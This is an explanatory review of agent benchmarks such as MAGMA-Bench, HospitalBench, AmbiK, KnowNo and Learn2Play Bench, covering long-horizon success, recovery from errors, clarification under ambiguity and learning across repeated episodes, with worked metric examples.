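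Besides ordinary success, Bernat and colleagues report two other scores. Goal completion is the share of required subgoals that the agent completes, averaged over episodes:

Goal completion = average of (subgoals completed / subgoals required)

Suppose an agent completes 4 of 4 subgoals in one episode, 3 of 5 in another and 2 of 10 in a third. Its goal completion is 60%, the average of 100%, 60% and 20%, although it finished only one of the three tasks. The score measures how far the agent got on average, but not why it stopped.

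Conditional robustness measures how well an agent's successes survive a disturbance:

Conditional robustness = tasks solved in both versions / tasks solved in the clean version

An agent that solves six of ten tasks in their clean versions and three of those six in their disturbed versions has a conditional robustness of 50%. A weaker agent that solves only two clean tasks, and also solves their disturbed versions, scores 100%. Conditional robustness is therefore misleading without the ordinary success rate, because a weak agent may keep all its successes by solving only the easiest tasks.

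When a user interrupted a job, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B kept a larger share of the successes it had without interruption than either of the two frontier models tested. But one of those models, GPT-6.1 Sol, still had a higher overall success rate under interruption.

### Longer horizons and new combinations

Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 261,646 examples of correct decisions. The table gives its percentage scores over clean and disturbed episodes combined. The last column is calculated from the short-task scores, assuming that every skill call succeeds independently with the same probability and that each task's horizon is the midpoint of its range.

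| Skill calls needed | Success before training | Success after training | Goal completion after training | Success predicted by compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 2.4 | 72.7 | 80.4 | – |
| 16–30 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 66.6 | 56 |
| 31–45 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 52.7 | 38 |
| 46–65 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 53.4 | 24 |
| 66–90 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | 14 |

Success fell from 73% on the shortest tasks to 22% on the longest, a smaller drop than compounding alone predicts. Most of the decline came between the first two rows, after which success fell more slowly than predicted. These results give no sign that individual skill calls keep getting harder as a task goes on, although a few easy long tasks could be masking such an effect.

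The longer tasks are also more likely to involve several robots. The four scenario families that use two or three robots supply 3 of the 13 shortest specifications but 12 of the 28 longest. In a separate comparison on clean episodes, the fine-tuned model solved 68% of tasks with one robot and 11% of tasks with several, so some of the fall in the table may come from having to coordinate robots. Length still seems to matter, because average goal completion also fell when Bernat and colleagues compared the shortest and longest tasks within each scenario. The fall ranged from 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

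The benchmark also tests compositional generalisation. The fine-tuned model solved 38% of new tasks with a familiar structure and 33% of tasks that combined familiar elements in a way new to the scenario. For example, a rule about where to put objects might be trained in only one scenario and tested only in another. The model solved 24% of tasks in Packaging, a scenario family left out of training.

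The five-point drop on new combinations is small enough to be chance, so these results give little evidence that agents find it especially hard to recombine familiar elements. The 14-point drop on Packaging is clearer, and the success rates in the table suggest that only about three of those points come from Packaging having more than its share of very long tasks. Even Packaging isn't entirely new, because it shares its skill interface and much of its vocabulary with the training scenarios.

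### Keeping track of unfinished work

To limit costs, Bernat and colleagues tested the frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini Robotics ER 2, on a sample of 215 episodes. Gemini's success fell as tasks got longer, while GPT-6.1 Sol's showed no steady trend. In the extra comparison on clean episodes, where nothing went wrong, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25 of 34 tasks with one robot and 26 of 35 with several. It didn't share the fine-tuned model's trouble with multiple robots, but it still failed about a quarter of these tasks.

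GPT-6.1 Sol was less reliable at returning to a job after an interruption. In the episodes with several robots, it resumed suspended work in 12 of 21 cases, while the fine-tuned model did so in none of its 12 cases. The fine-tuned model also reassigned or cancelled robots incorrectly in 22 of 27 decisions about interruptions, a mistake GPT-6.1 Sol never made.

Across the models, 61–65% of failed episodes ended either because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted or because it stopped making progress. Both are consistent with the agent losing track of what remained to be done. Some other failures may be errors in the test. In about a fifth of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, the model answered a question and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, judged the answer wrong.

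Bernat and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b as an agent to study how much its memory of the episode matters. It solved 5.7% of clean episodes with its full history, 3.0% with only the last 32 messages, and 1.0% with only the last eight. The agent evidently needed information from much earlier in the task.

Bernat and colleagues then split the work between two copies of the model, one to track the state of the task and the other to choose actions. This made performance worse, whether the first copy wrote a free-form summary or maintained a structured list of facts and goals. The second copy could not recover anything the summary left out. When they replaced the first copy with a correct list of the completed and remaining goals that the user had revealed so far, the agent did better than the single model with its full history.

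The model could therefore make better decisions when it was given the state of the task, but it could not reliably work out that state itself. However, the correct list both restores forgotten information and identifies which jobs are finished. The experiment used only a weak model, so it doesn't show how much a correct list would help GPT-6.1 Sol.

### HospitalBench

*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, November 2026) brings back camera input and physical contact, with ten simulated hospital chores for a wheeled robot with one arm. The agent acts by calling skills such as "pick" and "place". Each chore has five scored sub-tasks with no scene reset between them, and a run ends at the first failure.

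In one chore, an instrument count before the end of an operation, the agent has to:

1. pull a trolley to a mark
2. pick up whichever of two pairs of forceps the surgeon isn't keeping
3. lay the forceps on their outline on a mat
4. move them to their outline in a tray
5. lay a pair of scissors on the outline in the same row

Jena and colleagues use four kinds of link to make one sub-task depend on the one before:

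- **Cart position:** The agent parks a trolley or similar object, and the next sub-task has to work with it where it stands.
- **Choice:** The agent picks one of several valid options, and its choice sets the next target.
- **Placement:** The agent puts an object down, and the next sub-task starts from where it lies.
- **Fact shown once:** The agent needs information that appeared only during an earlier sub-task.

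The ten chores have 40 links: 14 cart positions, 16 choices and 10 placements. So far, only the first link in the instrument count also carries a fact that the agent is shown only once. A card on the trolley names the forceps to keep, and it appears only in the first picture of the first sub-task. The harness then deletes old pictures but keeps the agent's written messages, so the agent can know which forceps to take only if it wrote this down. If the harness kept the pictures, the same model could look back at the card, so this link tests note-taking only when the harness deletes them.

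A later sub-task in a sequence may not depend on the earlier ones. To check that it does, Jena and colleagues designed a test that shifts the earlier result while keeping it within the permitted limits. For example, a trolley may stand up to 8 cm from its mark. If a scripted robot parks it with an error of 0.7 cm, the test moves it a further 3.7 or 5.8 cm in each of eight directions, and also turns it. One version of the script then repeats its recorded movements, while another checks the scene and adjusts. The link between the sub-tasks passes if the fixed script always fails after a shift, the adjusting script always succeeds, and the fixed script works when nothing has been moved. When the earlier result is a choice, the test switches to the other valid option.

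This is a good test because it distinguishes a real dependence from a mere order of events. However, Jena and colleagues have run it on only one of the 40 links, with an earlier version of the chore. For the other 39, they rely on calculations with assumed errors.

### Where the hospital runs ended

Jena and colleagues have published 15 of 60 planned runs, covering three chores. The table shows how many sub-tasks each model completed before its first failure.

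| Chore and starting scene | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument count, scene 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Instrument count, scene 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Admission paperwork, scene 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Admission paperwork, scene 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Infusion alarms, scene 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers of runs that completed each sub-task were 15, 8, 4, 2 and 2. The first number means little, because the instructions for that sub-task spell out the calls to make. About half the remaining runs failed at each of the next three sub-tasks, and both runs that reached the last one completed it. A constant 50% chance of success would produce almost the same pattern, so there is no sign that the agents did worse at later sub-tasks. But with so few runs, a real decline could easily go unnoticed.

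The details of the failures are more useful than the totals because they suggest that the models had more trouble with particular skills than with using earlier results. In the infusion chore, all three models failed to push a pole to within 10 cm of its mark, leaving it 52 to 89 cm away. Opus 5.5 tried to push it 17 times, and every call failed. The two GPT models each pushed it once and then spent nearly all their remaining calls looking around. In the paperwork chore, two of the models repeatedly failed to open a drawer. Confirming this interpretation would require testing each sub-task alone, which Jena and colleagues plan to do but have not yet reported.

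The results for the fact shown once are also unclear. Six runs reached the sub-task with the two pairs of forceps, and three passed it. Two of the others took the pair the card said to keep, and one never picked up either. But the agents chose the curved pair in four of the five runs where they picked one up, whatever the card said. They may have remembered the card, or they may have mostly preferred curved forceps.

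The runs included 189 failed calls, such as an attempt to reach an object that was too far away. The next call was different in 168 cases and worked in 111 (59%, compared with 81% of calls overall). A working next call does not necessarily show recovery, because "look" never failed and an agent could meet this standard just by turning its camera. Only 50 of the 189 failures were followed by both a working call and eventual success on the sub-task.

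Jena and colleagues don't rank the models because they ran each combination of model, chore and starting scene at most once, and a repeat could change any entry in the table. They also report that seven chores have no runs, and that they used Opus 5.5 to choose the version of the instrument count, so that model's scores on the count are not independent of the design. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a robot system succeeded at least once on 88 tasks but succeeded in all ten evaluated instances on only 11.

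### Recovery within an episode

An agent that fails, tries something else and then succeeds may have used an ability it already had rather than learned from its failure. For example, a person who finds a door locked and takes out a key has responded to a problem, but has not necessarily learned anything about locks.

Tests of recovery often start the agent in a situation that has already gone wrong. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) saved simulated scenes in which an object was in the wrong place, the robot's arm was blocking the view or a required object was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 49% of these errors, and Qwen3.8-Max corrected 58%. But they completed the rest of the task without any wrong grasps or placements in only 12% and 27% of cases, respectively.

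The models had no earlier episodes to learn from in this test. If researchers restored the same scene the next day, with no stored notes, the models would have to solve the problem from scratch. A high recovery rate would therefore not show that the models had learned anything.

The choice of errors also affects the recovery score. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested trained robot policies, which are not LLM agents, on errors from the middle of tasks. One policy succeeded 98.8% of the time from the normal starting position but only 48.0% after an error. The researchers removed very easy and very hard cases, so 48% isn't its recovery rate in ordinary use. In another simulator, policies recovered from only 15–20% of the errors taken from their own failed attempts, while other policies recovered from 58–70% of the same errors. An agent may therefore score higher on recovery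 when a test uses another agent's errors instead of its own.

Recovery also depends on what the harness shows the agent. In *MemArbiter*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in ALFWorld, the text-based household game. They gave Qwen3.6-27B up to 500 tokens of memory from the current episode. When this memory held only the latest observations and actions, the next action after a failure worked 18.5% of the time, and the model repeated the failed action 80.8% of the time. When the harness sorted the memory into goals, current state, past attempts and other categories, the next action worked 59.9% of the time. Both times, the model had the same weights and no experience from earlier episodes. Dong and colleagues note that an action that works doesn't always bring the task closer to completion.

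Some results look more like learning during an episode. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents doing computer and web tasks, with no robot or simulated body. The agents recovered from 725. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same task, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type.

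The agents may have reused a solution they had just found. But an error that an agent has already fixed is probably easy for that agent, so we would expect it to fix similar errors more often anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete the first recovery from the agent's history and see whether the agent handles the second error less well.

Agents that recovered from only some of their errors completed 18.0% of tasks, about the same as the 20.6% for agents that recovered from none. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0%. In a chain of dependent stages, one unrepaired error can be enough to fail the task even if the agent repairs the others.

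Even when an agent does learn within an episode, it loses what it learned afterwards unless something saves it. In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents often discard successful corrections and have to rediscover them later. Their experiments concern database queries, but a household agent could have the same problem.

Suppose an agent tries to put food into a closed microwave in each of ten episodes, notices the problem every time and opens the door. It has recovered from all ten errors but learned nothing from one episode to the next. An agent that learned from the first episode would open the door first in the other nine, so it would make only one such error and record only one recovery.

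## Ambiguous instructions, scenes and failures

In most of the tests so far, the instruction had one meaning and the agent only had to carry it out. A household agent will often have less to go on. Researchers test three kinds of ambiguity:

- **Instruction:** A user asks for "the mug" in a kitchen with two mugs. The test is whether the agent finds out which one the user means.
- **Scene:** A bowl stands near a drawer and a stove, and a robot could sensibly put it in one or on the other. The test is whether the robot follows the instruction or does whatever the scene suggests.
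- **Failure:** A gripper closes on a cup and comes up empty. The cup may have slipped, or the robot may have stood too far away. The test is whether the agent's next action suits the real cause.

### Asking, inferring and guessing

An agent faced with two mugs can ask which one the user wants, work it out from something the user said earlier, or guess. A success rate doesn't show which of these the agent did. A guess is right half the time, so if half the tasks in a test are ambiguous in this way, an agent that guesses on those and completes all the others will average 75% without noticing any ambiguity.

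Researchers can separate the three responses by giving the same request after different conversations. If the user has said nothing about mugs, the agent should ask. If the user has said that guests get the ceramic mug, and the request is for a guest, the agent should fetch the ceramic one without asking. An agent that always picks the ceramic mug would pass this version but fail another in which the user has said that guests get the glass mug. An agent that always asks would bother the user needlessly in both.

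*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that depend on earlier rules. In a simulated warehouse, the user first sends all objects to area 1, then says that object 1 must go to area 2 from now on. Later the user says only "Launch a cycle for all objects", and the agent has to apply both rules. The user also sends object 3 to area 2 as an exception for one cycle, and the agent must send it back to area 1 in the next.

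Lucky guesses can account for most of an agent's successes. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop and browse on simulated websites while receiving video from the user's point of view. These are web tasks, not embodied ones. In one task, the user wants the candy right next to a blue bag, but there is a different candy on each side of it. Four agents put the correct candy in the cart and passed, though only one of them had asked which side the user meant. In 69 of the 78 successful runs that Chen and colleagues audited, the agent made its final choice while the request could still have meant at least two different items.

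### KnowNo and calibrated uncertainty

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. Suppose the user says "place the bowl in the microwave", and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option.

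Language models are often overconfident, so Ren and colleagues adjust for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers. They collected 400 example cases, labelled the correct option in each, and looked at how much confidence the model had given it. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. The method then sets a threshold that the correct option met in roughly 1 − ε of the examples. In a new case x, the robot keeps every option y that meets the threshold:

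C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

Here f is the model's confidence and 1 − q̂ is the threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the user to choose. Suppose the correct option had a confidence of at least 0.2 in 85% of the examples, so the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot uses it.

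The method guarantees that the correct option is in the set at least 1 − ε of the time, as long as new cases resemble the examples. This guarantee extends to task completion only if the user also answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

In a real kitchen, a robot using KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it completed 51%. In a task with several steps, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. Its success rate rose from 38% without help to 74% with KnowNo, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

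The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a model with poor judgement can meet the target success rate by asking more. Ren and colleagues also tried the kitchen tasks, without the robot, on a version of GPT-3.5 that favoured some answer letters over others. The planned steps still met the target, but the model needed help in 86% of cases.

### AmbiK

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks to test whether models ask for clarification at the right times. The two tasks in a pair differ by a few words. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, one task is to make coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the other is to make it in "a mug". The tasks are entirely in text, with no simulator or robot.

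The correct response depends on what kind of knowledge would resolve the ambiguity. In 42% of the ambiguous tasks, only the user's preference can resolve it, so the agent should ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough, for example to choose the toaster for toasting bread. In the other 15.5%, the agent needs to know about kitchen safety, such as which plates can go in a microwave. Ivanova and colleagues count asking as correct only when the answer depends on the user's preference, though they consider needless questions about safety less annoying than other needless questions.

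Under this rule, an agent that never asks questions scores well on average. Half of the 2,000 tasks are unambiguous, and 58% of the rest need no question, so never asking is correct in 79% of tasks. Ivanova and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each group separately.

The tests covered KnowNo and four other methods, using models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked for help in any group of tasks. LofreeCP, which estimates uncertainty from repeated answers, asked in 99 to 100% of tasks in every group when it used Llama-2-7B. KnowNo with Llama-3-8B asked about equally often whether or not it should have, in 50% of the tasks where it should have asked and 52% of the unambiguous ones.

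The pairs also show whether a method keeps more options when the instruction is ambiguous. The best combination did so in 44% of pairs. This is not evidence of understanding, because if the number of options varied at random regardless of wording, the ambiguous version would have more options in up to half of the pairs.

The methods, as well as the models, may have contributed to these failures. Ivanova and colleagues set KnowNo to keep the correct option 80% of the time, but with GPT-3.5 the options it kept contained only 28% of the expected keywords, even for unambiguous instructions. This suggests that the calibration didn't work as intended on these tasks.

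AmbiK can't test inference from earlier conversation because Ivanova and colleagues deliberately exclude it. If a user asks for the ceramic cup and then says "Put the cup on the kitchen table", most people would know which cup to move. In AmbiK, the second request counts as ambiguous whenever the kitchen has several cups.

### Asking and then doing the task

Later benchmarks let the agent ask a question and then finish the task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, made a version of the text game ALFWorld in which about half the instructions lack either the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks about one of these, it receives the full instruction and carries on. Two scores describe its questions:

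Precision = incomplete tasks on which it asked / all tasks on which it asked

Recall = incomplete tasks on which it asked / all incomplete tasks

With an ordinary prompt, GLM-4.7 succeeded on 64.7% of tasks but had a recall of only 4.5%. It correctly decided whether to ask in 58.8% of tasks, so in at least 5.9% it must have decided wrongly and still succeeded, most likely by guessing.

Matsnev then had the models rate how complete the request was before each action, and ask a question if the rating passed a threshold. GLM-4.7's recall rose to 60.9%, but its success rose only to 68.9%, so success alone would not have shown the large change in behaviour. DeepSeek-v3.2's recall was already 90% with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt raised it to 93%, but success fell from 54.0% to 22.9%.

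F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Across the five models, the new prompt raised the average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68, but an agent that asked on every task would score 0.67, with a precision of about 50% and a recall of 100%. The share of correct decisions is more informative here. It rose from 58% to 68%, compared with about 50% for an agent that always asked.

*SG-CoT* (2026) also scores whether a robot recognises ambiguity separately from whether it finally succeeds. It uses final success to judge the robot's clarifying question as well, since a poor question won't resolve the ambiguity. But a robot could ask a useless question and still succeed by guessing correctly.

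Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, combine success and questions into one score. In their Ask-to-Act task, a simulated robot has to fetch a particular object in a home that contains several similar ones. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. If K is the smallest number of questions that would identify the object, a successful episode scores:

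1 / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions)

A failed episode scores 0. When one question is enough, an agent that brings the right cup scores 1 if it asks only that question, and 1/2 if it guesses without asking or asks an extra question.

GPT-4o, given worked examples and a complete written description of the home, succeeded in 96.2% of episodes in new homes but averaged only 49.7% on this score. It asked 2.3 times as many questions as necessary. When it had to explore the home to find out what was there, its success rate fell to 61.8%. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a much smaller model for the task. Using images from the robot's camera, it succeeded in 89.8% of episodes and scored 63.2%. Its success rate fell to 65.2% on tasks that needed more questions than its training tasks. Models trained to do the task without asking questions did about as well as chance, so the task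 requires asking them.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also found that models trained with a larger allowance of questions succeeded more often. A plain success rate therefore rises with excessive questioning as well as lucky guesses. Their score penalises both, but it gives one missing question the same penalty as one needless question. That may be reasonable when an agent is choosing a cup, but not when it fails to ask whether a metal bowl should go in the microwave.

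Two other studies look at how much agents depend on wording. *VagueBench* (2026) removes details from instructions by type: descriptions of objects, steps to follow, constraints and background knowledge. This can show which details an agent relied on, although a vaguer instruction is not always ambiguous, since "the mug" is clear if the kitchen has only one. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings failed to recognise ambiguous questions. Larger models and better prompts helped only superficially, because the models relied more on the wording of the question than on what they saw.

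### Scenes that permit several tasks

Robots trained on demonstrations can have the opposite problem and rely on what they see without needing the instructions. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It compared a policy trained normally with one that never saw the instructions in training or testing. Both are trained robot policies, not prompted LLM agents. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

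| LIBERO task set | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task, so a policy that has learned what to do in each scene can succeed without the instruction. In the Goal set, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The set has ten tasks, so a policy that always did the same one would score about 9.8%.

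Information theory gives a limit on how much an instruction can matter. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action depends on the instruction once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known. If each scene has only one task, the right side is zero, and we can't distinguish a policy that uses the instruction from one that ignores it. With two equally likely tasks per scene, the limit is one bit, and with ten it is about 3.3 bits.

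Lian and colleagues' experiment shows that a policy can pass most of these tests without instructions. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that ordinary robot policies often ignore their instructions. The normally trained policy must have used its instructions in the Goal set to score 97.4%. To find out whether it also used them in the other three sets, researchers would need to put it in a familiar scene and ask it to do something different.

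On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, a policy without instructions scored 44.6%, and one with instructions scored 47.8%. Neither the 47.8% score nor the first three LIBERO scores are good evidence that a robot understands instructions.

Prompted LLM agents may not share this shortcut, since they haven't learned from many demonstrations that pair a scene with one job. But they may still guess a likely chore from general knowledge, such as washing a dirty plate beside a sink. Researchers can check this by running the agent with no instruction, or by giving it two different instructions in the same scene. Chen and colleagues run the reverse check on their web tasks, rewriting or replacing requests that an agent could satisfy without watching the video.

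### A failed grasp

When an action fails, the agent has to decide whether its choice was wrong or it was unlucky. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup and fails to grasp it. If the cup slipped, the robot chose well and can try again. If the robot was too far away, as happened with the can in the trials of Rui and colleagues, trying again from the same place will never work.

Suppose the robot stands close enough 80% of the time. From there, a grasp still fails 20% of the time, and from too far away it always fails. After one failed grasp, the chance that the robot is close enough falls from 80% to 44%:

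(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.44

A second grasp from the same place would tell the two causes apart. If it works, the robot was close enough and the first failure was a slip. If it fails, the chance that the robot is close enough drops to 14%, and the robot should move. Moving closer straight away may get the cup sooner, but it should work whichever cause was responsible, so it wouldn't reveal why the first grasp failed.

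This reasoning assumes that slips are independent. If the cup is wet, it may slip every time, and two failures would wrongly suggest that the robot was too far away. Looking at the cup between attempts would help. If it has moved or tipped over, the gripper must have touched it, so it was within reach.

The right lesson for later attempts depends on the cause of the failure. If the robot was too far away, it should stand closer next time. If the cup slipped, there may be nothing to learn, and an agent that writes "stand closer" has saved a lesson based on the wrong cause.

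### Re-running a failure

In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment before a failure and change one thing. They can repeat the decision with different random slips to find out whether the agent was unlucky, or keep the slips the same and try a different decision to find out whether it would have worked.

Bernat and colleagues, who also built MAGMA-Bench, use the second method to produce training examples. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempts tasks in a simulator that sometimes makes grasps fail or hides objects. When it fails a stage, a larger model with access to the full task rules acts as a coach, suggesting where the first wrong decision was and proposing a different action. For example, after a failed grasp, the small model may try to put down a cube it isn't holding. The decision to grasp was reasonable, but the small model was wrong to carry on as if the grasp had worked, so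 the coach might propose grasping again.

The coach may be wrong, so the simulator goes back to the state before the suspected mistake and tries the new action. The random disturbances for that stage stay the same. The small model then continues from there, and each candidate action gets a score:

Score = continuations that complete the stage / continuations tried

Bernat and colleagues train the small model on the highest-scoring action, provided its score isn't zero. Only 54.5% of the coach's proposals passed the check. Without it, nearly half of the proposals would have gone into training with no evidence that they helped.

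In tests on 60 new tasks with deliberate failures, such as missed objects and failed grasps, the trained model recovered in 26.3% on average. Training it on the coach's unchecked proposals gave only 5.0%. The best alternative, which let the larger model retry each failed stage up to ten times and trained on its successes, gave 16.7%. When the simulator tried two actions at each step instead of one, recovery with the coach and the check rose to 40.0%.

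Some of the advantage over the retry method may come from having more training examples. Bernat and colleagues gave every method the same 180 tasks, but their method produced 3,769 examples and the retry method produced 1,946. The gain in recovery barely carried over to complete tasks when the model took one action per step. It completed 16.8% of them, against 15.8% for the best alternative. With two actions per step, it completed 38.4%, against 27.0% for a model trained on the larger model's attempts under the same conditions.

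A successful re-run doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. If the robot drops one cube and the re-run succeeds with another, the first cube may still have been a sensible choice given the information the robot had. Knowing which action works after a failure is enough for training, but to judge the original decision, researchers would also have to repeat it with different random outcomes.

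This method changes the model's weights, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent can learn from its own failures during use. They also depend on returning the environment to an exact earlier state, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. However, Bernat and colleagues also tested the finished model on a real robot arm without the coach or the simulator. It succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two alternatives, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

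## Repeated attempts and learning curves

An agent can't rewind a real kitchen to before a mistake, but it can usually start the task again. To test whether an agent learns on the fly, researchers have it play several episodes in a row, keeping its weights fixed and carrying some memory from each episode to the next. Plotting the episode scores in order gives a learning curve.

In some tests, every episode starts from the same state, so the agent can improve by repeating whatever worked last time. In others, the details change between episodes while a hidden rule stays the same, so the agent has to learn something that applies across episodes.

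Most of the evidence comes from text games, which involve no body and at most a described space.

### Playing the same game again

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, introduced the Jericho Test-Time Learning benchmark, or J-TTL. The agent plays one text adventure, such as Detective or Zork, for a session of K episodes. Each episode allows up to 110 commands, and the game then returns to exactly the same starting point. If R(e) is the score in episode e and Rmax is the highest score the game allows, the session as a whole scores:

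Area under the curve = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K)] / (K × Rmax)

This measure is the average score as a share of the maximum, so it can't separate learning from initial ability. An agent that scores 20, 30, 45, 50 and 55 out of 100 gets 0.40, and so does an agent that scores 40 every time. He et al. therefore include a static agent that carries nothing over between episodes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this agent averaged 0.11 over six games. Keeping full transcripts of earlier episodes raised the average to 0.13, and written reflections raised it to 0.32.

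Their own method, EvoTest, reached 0.47. After each episode, a second model reads the transcript and proposes new versions of the agent's prompt, stored memory, settings and helper code. The software then chooses between the old version and the new ones by this score:

Average score so far + β√(log N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of episodes played, n is how many times the agent has used that version, and β sets the strength of the bonus for versions with few trials. If a new version does badly, its average falls and the agent can go back to the old one. This matters because a single lucky episode can make a poor version look good. Removing the rule lowered the score on Detective from 0.94 to 0.68.

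Some of EvoTest's gain probably comes from the second model teaching the agent. The second model was OpenAI's o3, and when the much smaller Qwen3-8B replaced it, the score on Detective fell to 0.68, still far above the static agent's 0.21. Reinforcement learning during the session averaged 0.30, and the choice of model also explains much of EvoTest's lead over it. When He and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for everything, on three of the games, the lead shrank, with EvoTest scoring 0.35 and reinforcement learning 0.31.

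All six games are public, so the models' training data may include text about them. An agent that improves at Zork may be recalling a solution instead of working one out.

### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with invented rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. The agent is given its goal and the available actions, but has to discover the rules by playing. ARC-AGI-3 also uses unfamiliar games, but presents them visually.

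Ten of the games are fixed, so the same instance returns in every episode. In GemForge, for example, the player learns which ingredients combine into valuable gems. The other ten are reshuffled between episodes. In Poisoner, for example, the player serves dishes to a king and learns his tastes from what he accepts or refuses. His tastes stay the same across episodes, but the menu changes.

Fifteen games last five episodes each. The five hardest last ten episodes each, and each counts three times as much as one of the other games, so they make up half of the total score. Each agent plays every game in three independent runs. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is a proven maximum in 14 games and a partial or estimated one in the other six.

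Li and colleagues report four measures:

- **Peak:** the highest score in each run, averaged over the three runs.
- **Mean:** the average score over all episodes.
- **Learning gain:** the average of the last k episodes minus the average of the first k, where k is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game.
- **Learning slope:** the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

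If yₜ is the score in episode t, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the episode numbers and the scores, the slope is:

Learning slope = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The scores 20, 30, 45, 50 and 55 from the earlier example have a peak of 55 and a mean of 40. The last two episodes average 52.5 and the first two average 25, so the learning gain is 27.5. The slope is 90 / 10 = 9 points per episode. An agent that scores 80 every time has a peak and mean of 80 but a gain and slope of zero. It plays much better, but its scores are no evidence that it learned between episodes.

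Gain and slope can penalise fast learners. Suppose one agent scores 20 and then 80 in each of the next four episodes, while another scores 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The first agent made all of its improvement after one episode, yet its gain is 30 and its slope is 12, compared with 45 and 15 for the second. Only its mean is higher, at 68 against 50. An agent that starts with a high score also has less room to improve, so the four measures have to be read together.

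### Eleven models in one harness

Li and colleagues ran 11 models in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents that also lets the model run programs and save files.

| Model | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
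| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 | +5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 | +2.47 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | +3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 | +3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |

Every model improved. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and mean, but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain and the steepest slope.

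The spread between runs suggests that two models' learning gains need to differ by about six or seven points before we can rule out chance. Opus 5.5 clearly played better than Qwen, with a mean almost ten points higher, but Qwen's 2.2-point lead in learning gain could easily be luck. Models that played better mostly also improved more. The six models with the highest peaks gained 17 to 25 points, and the other five gained 9 to 16.

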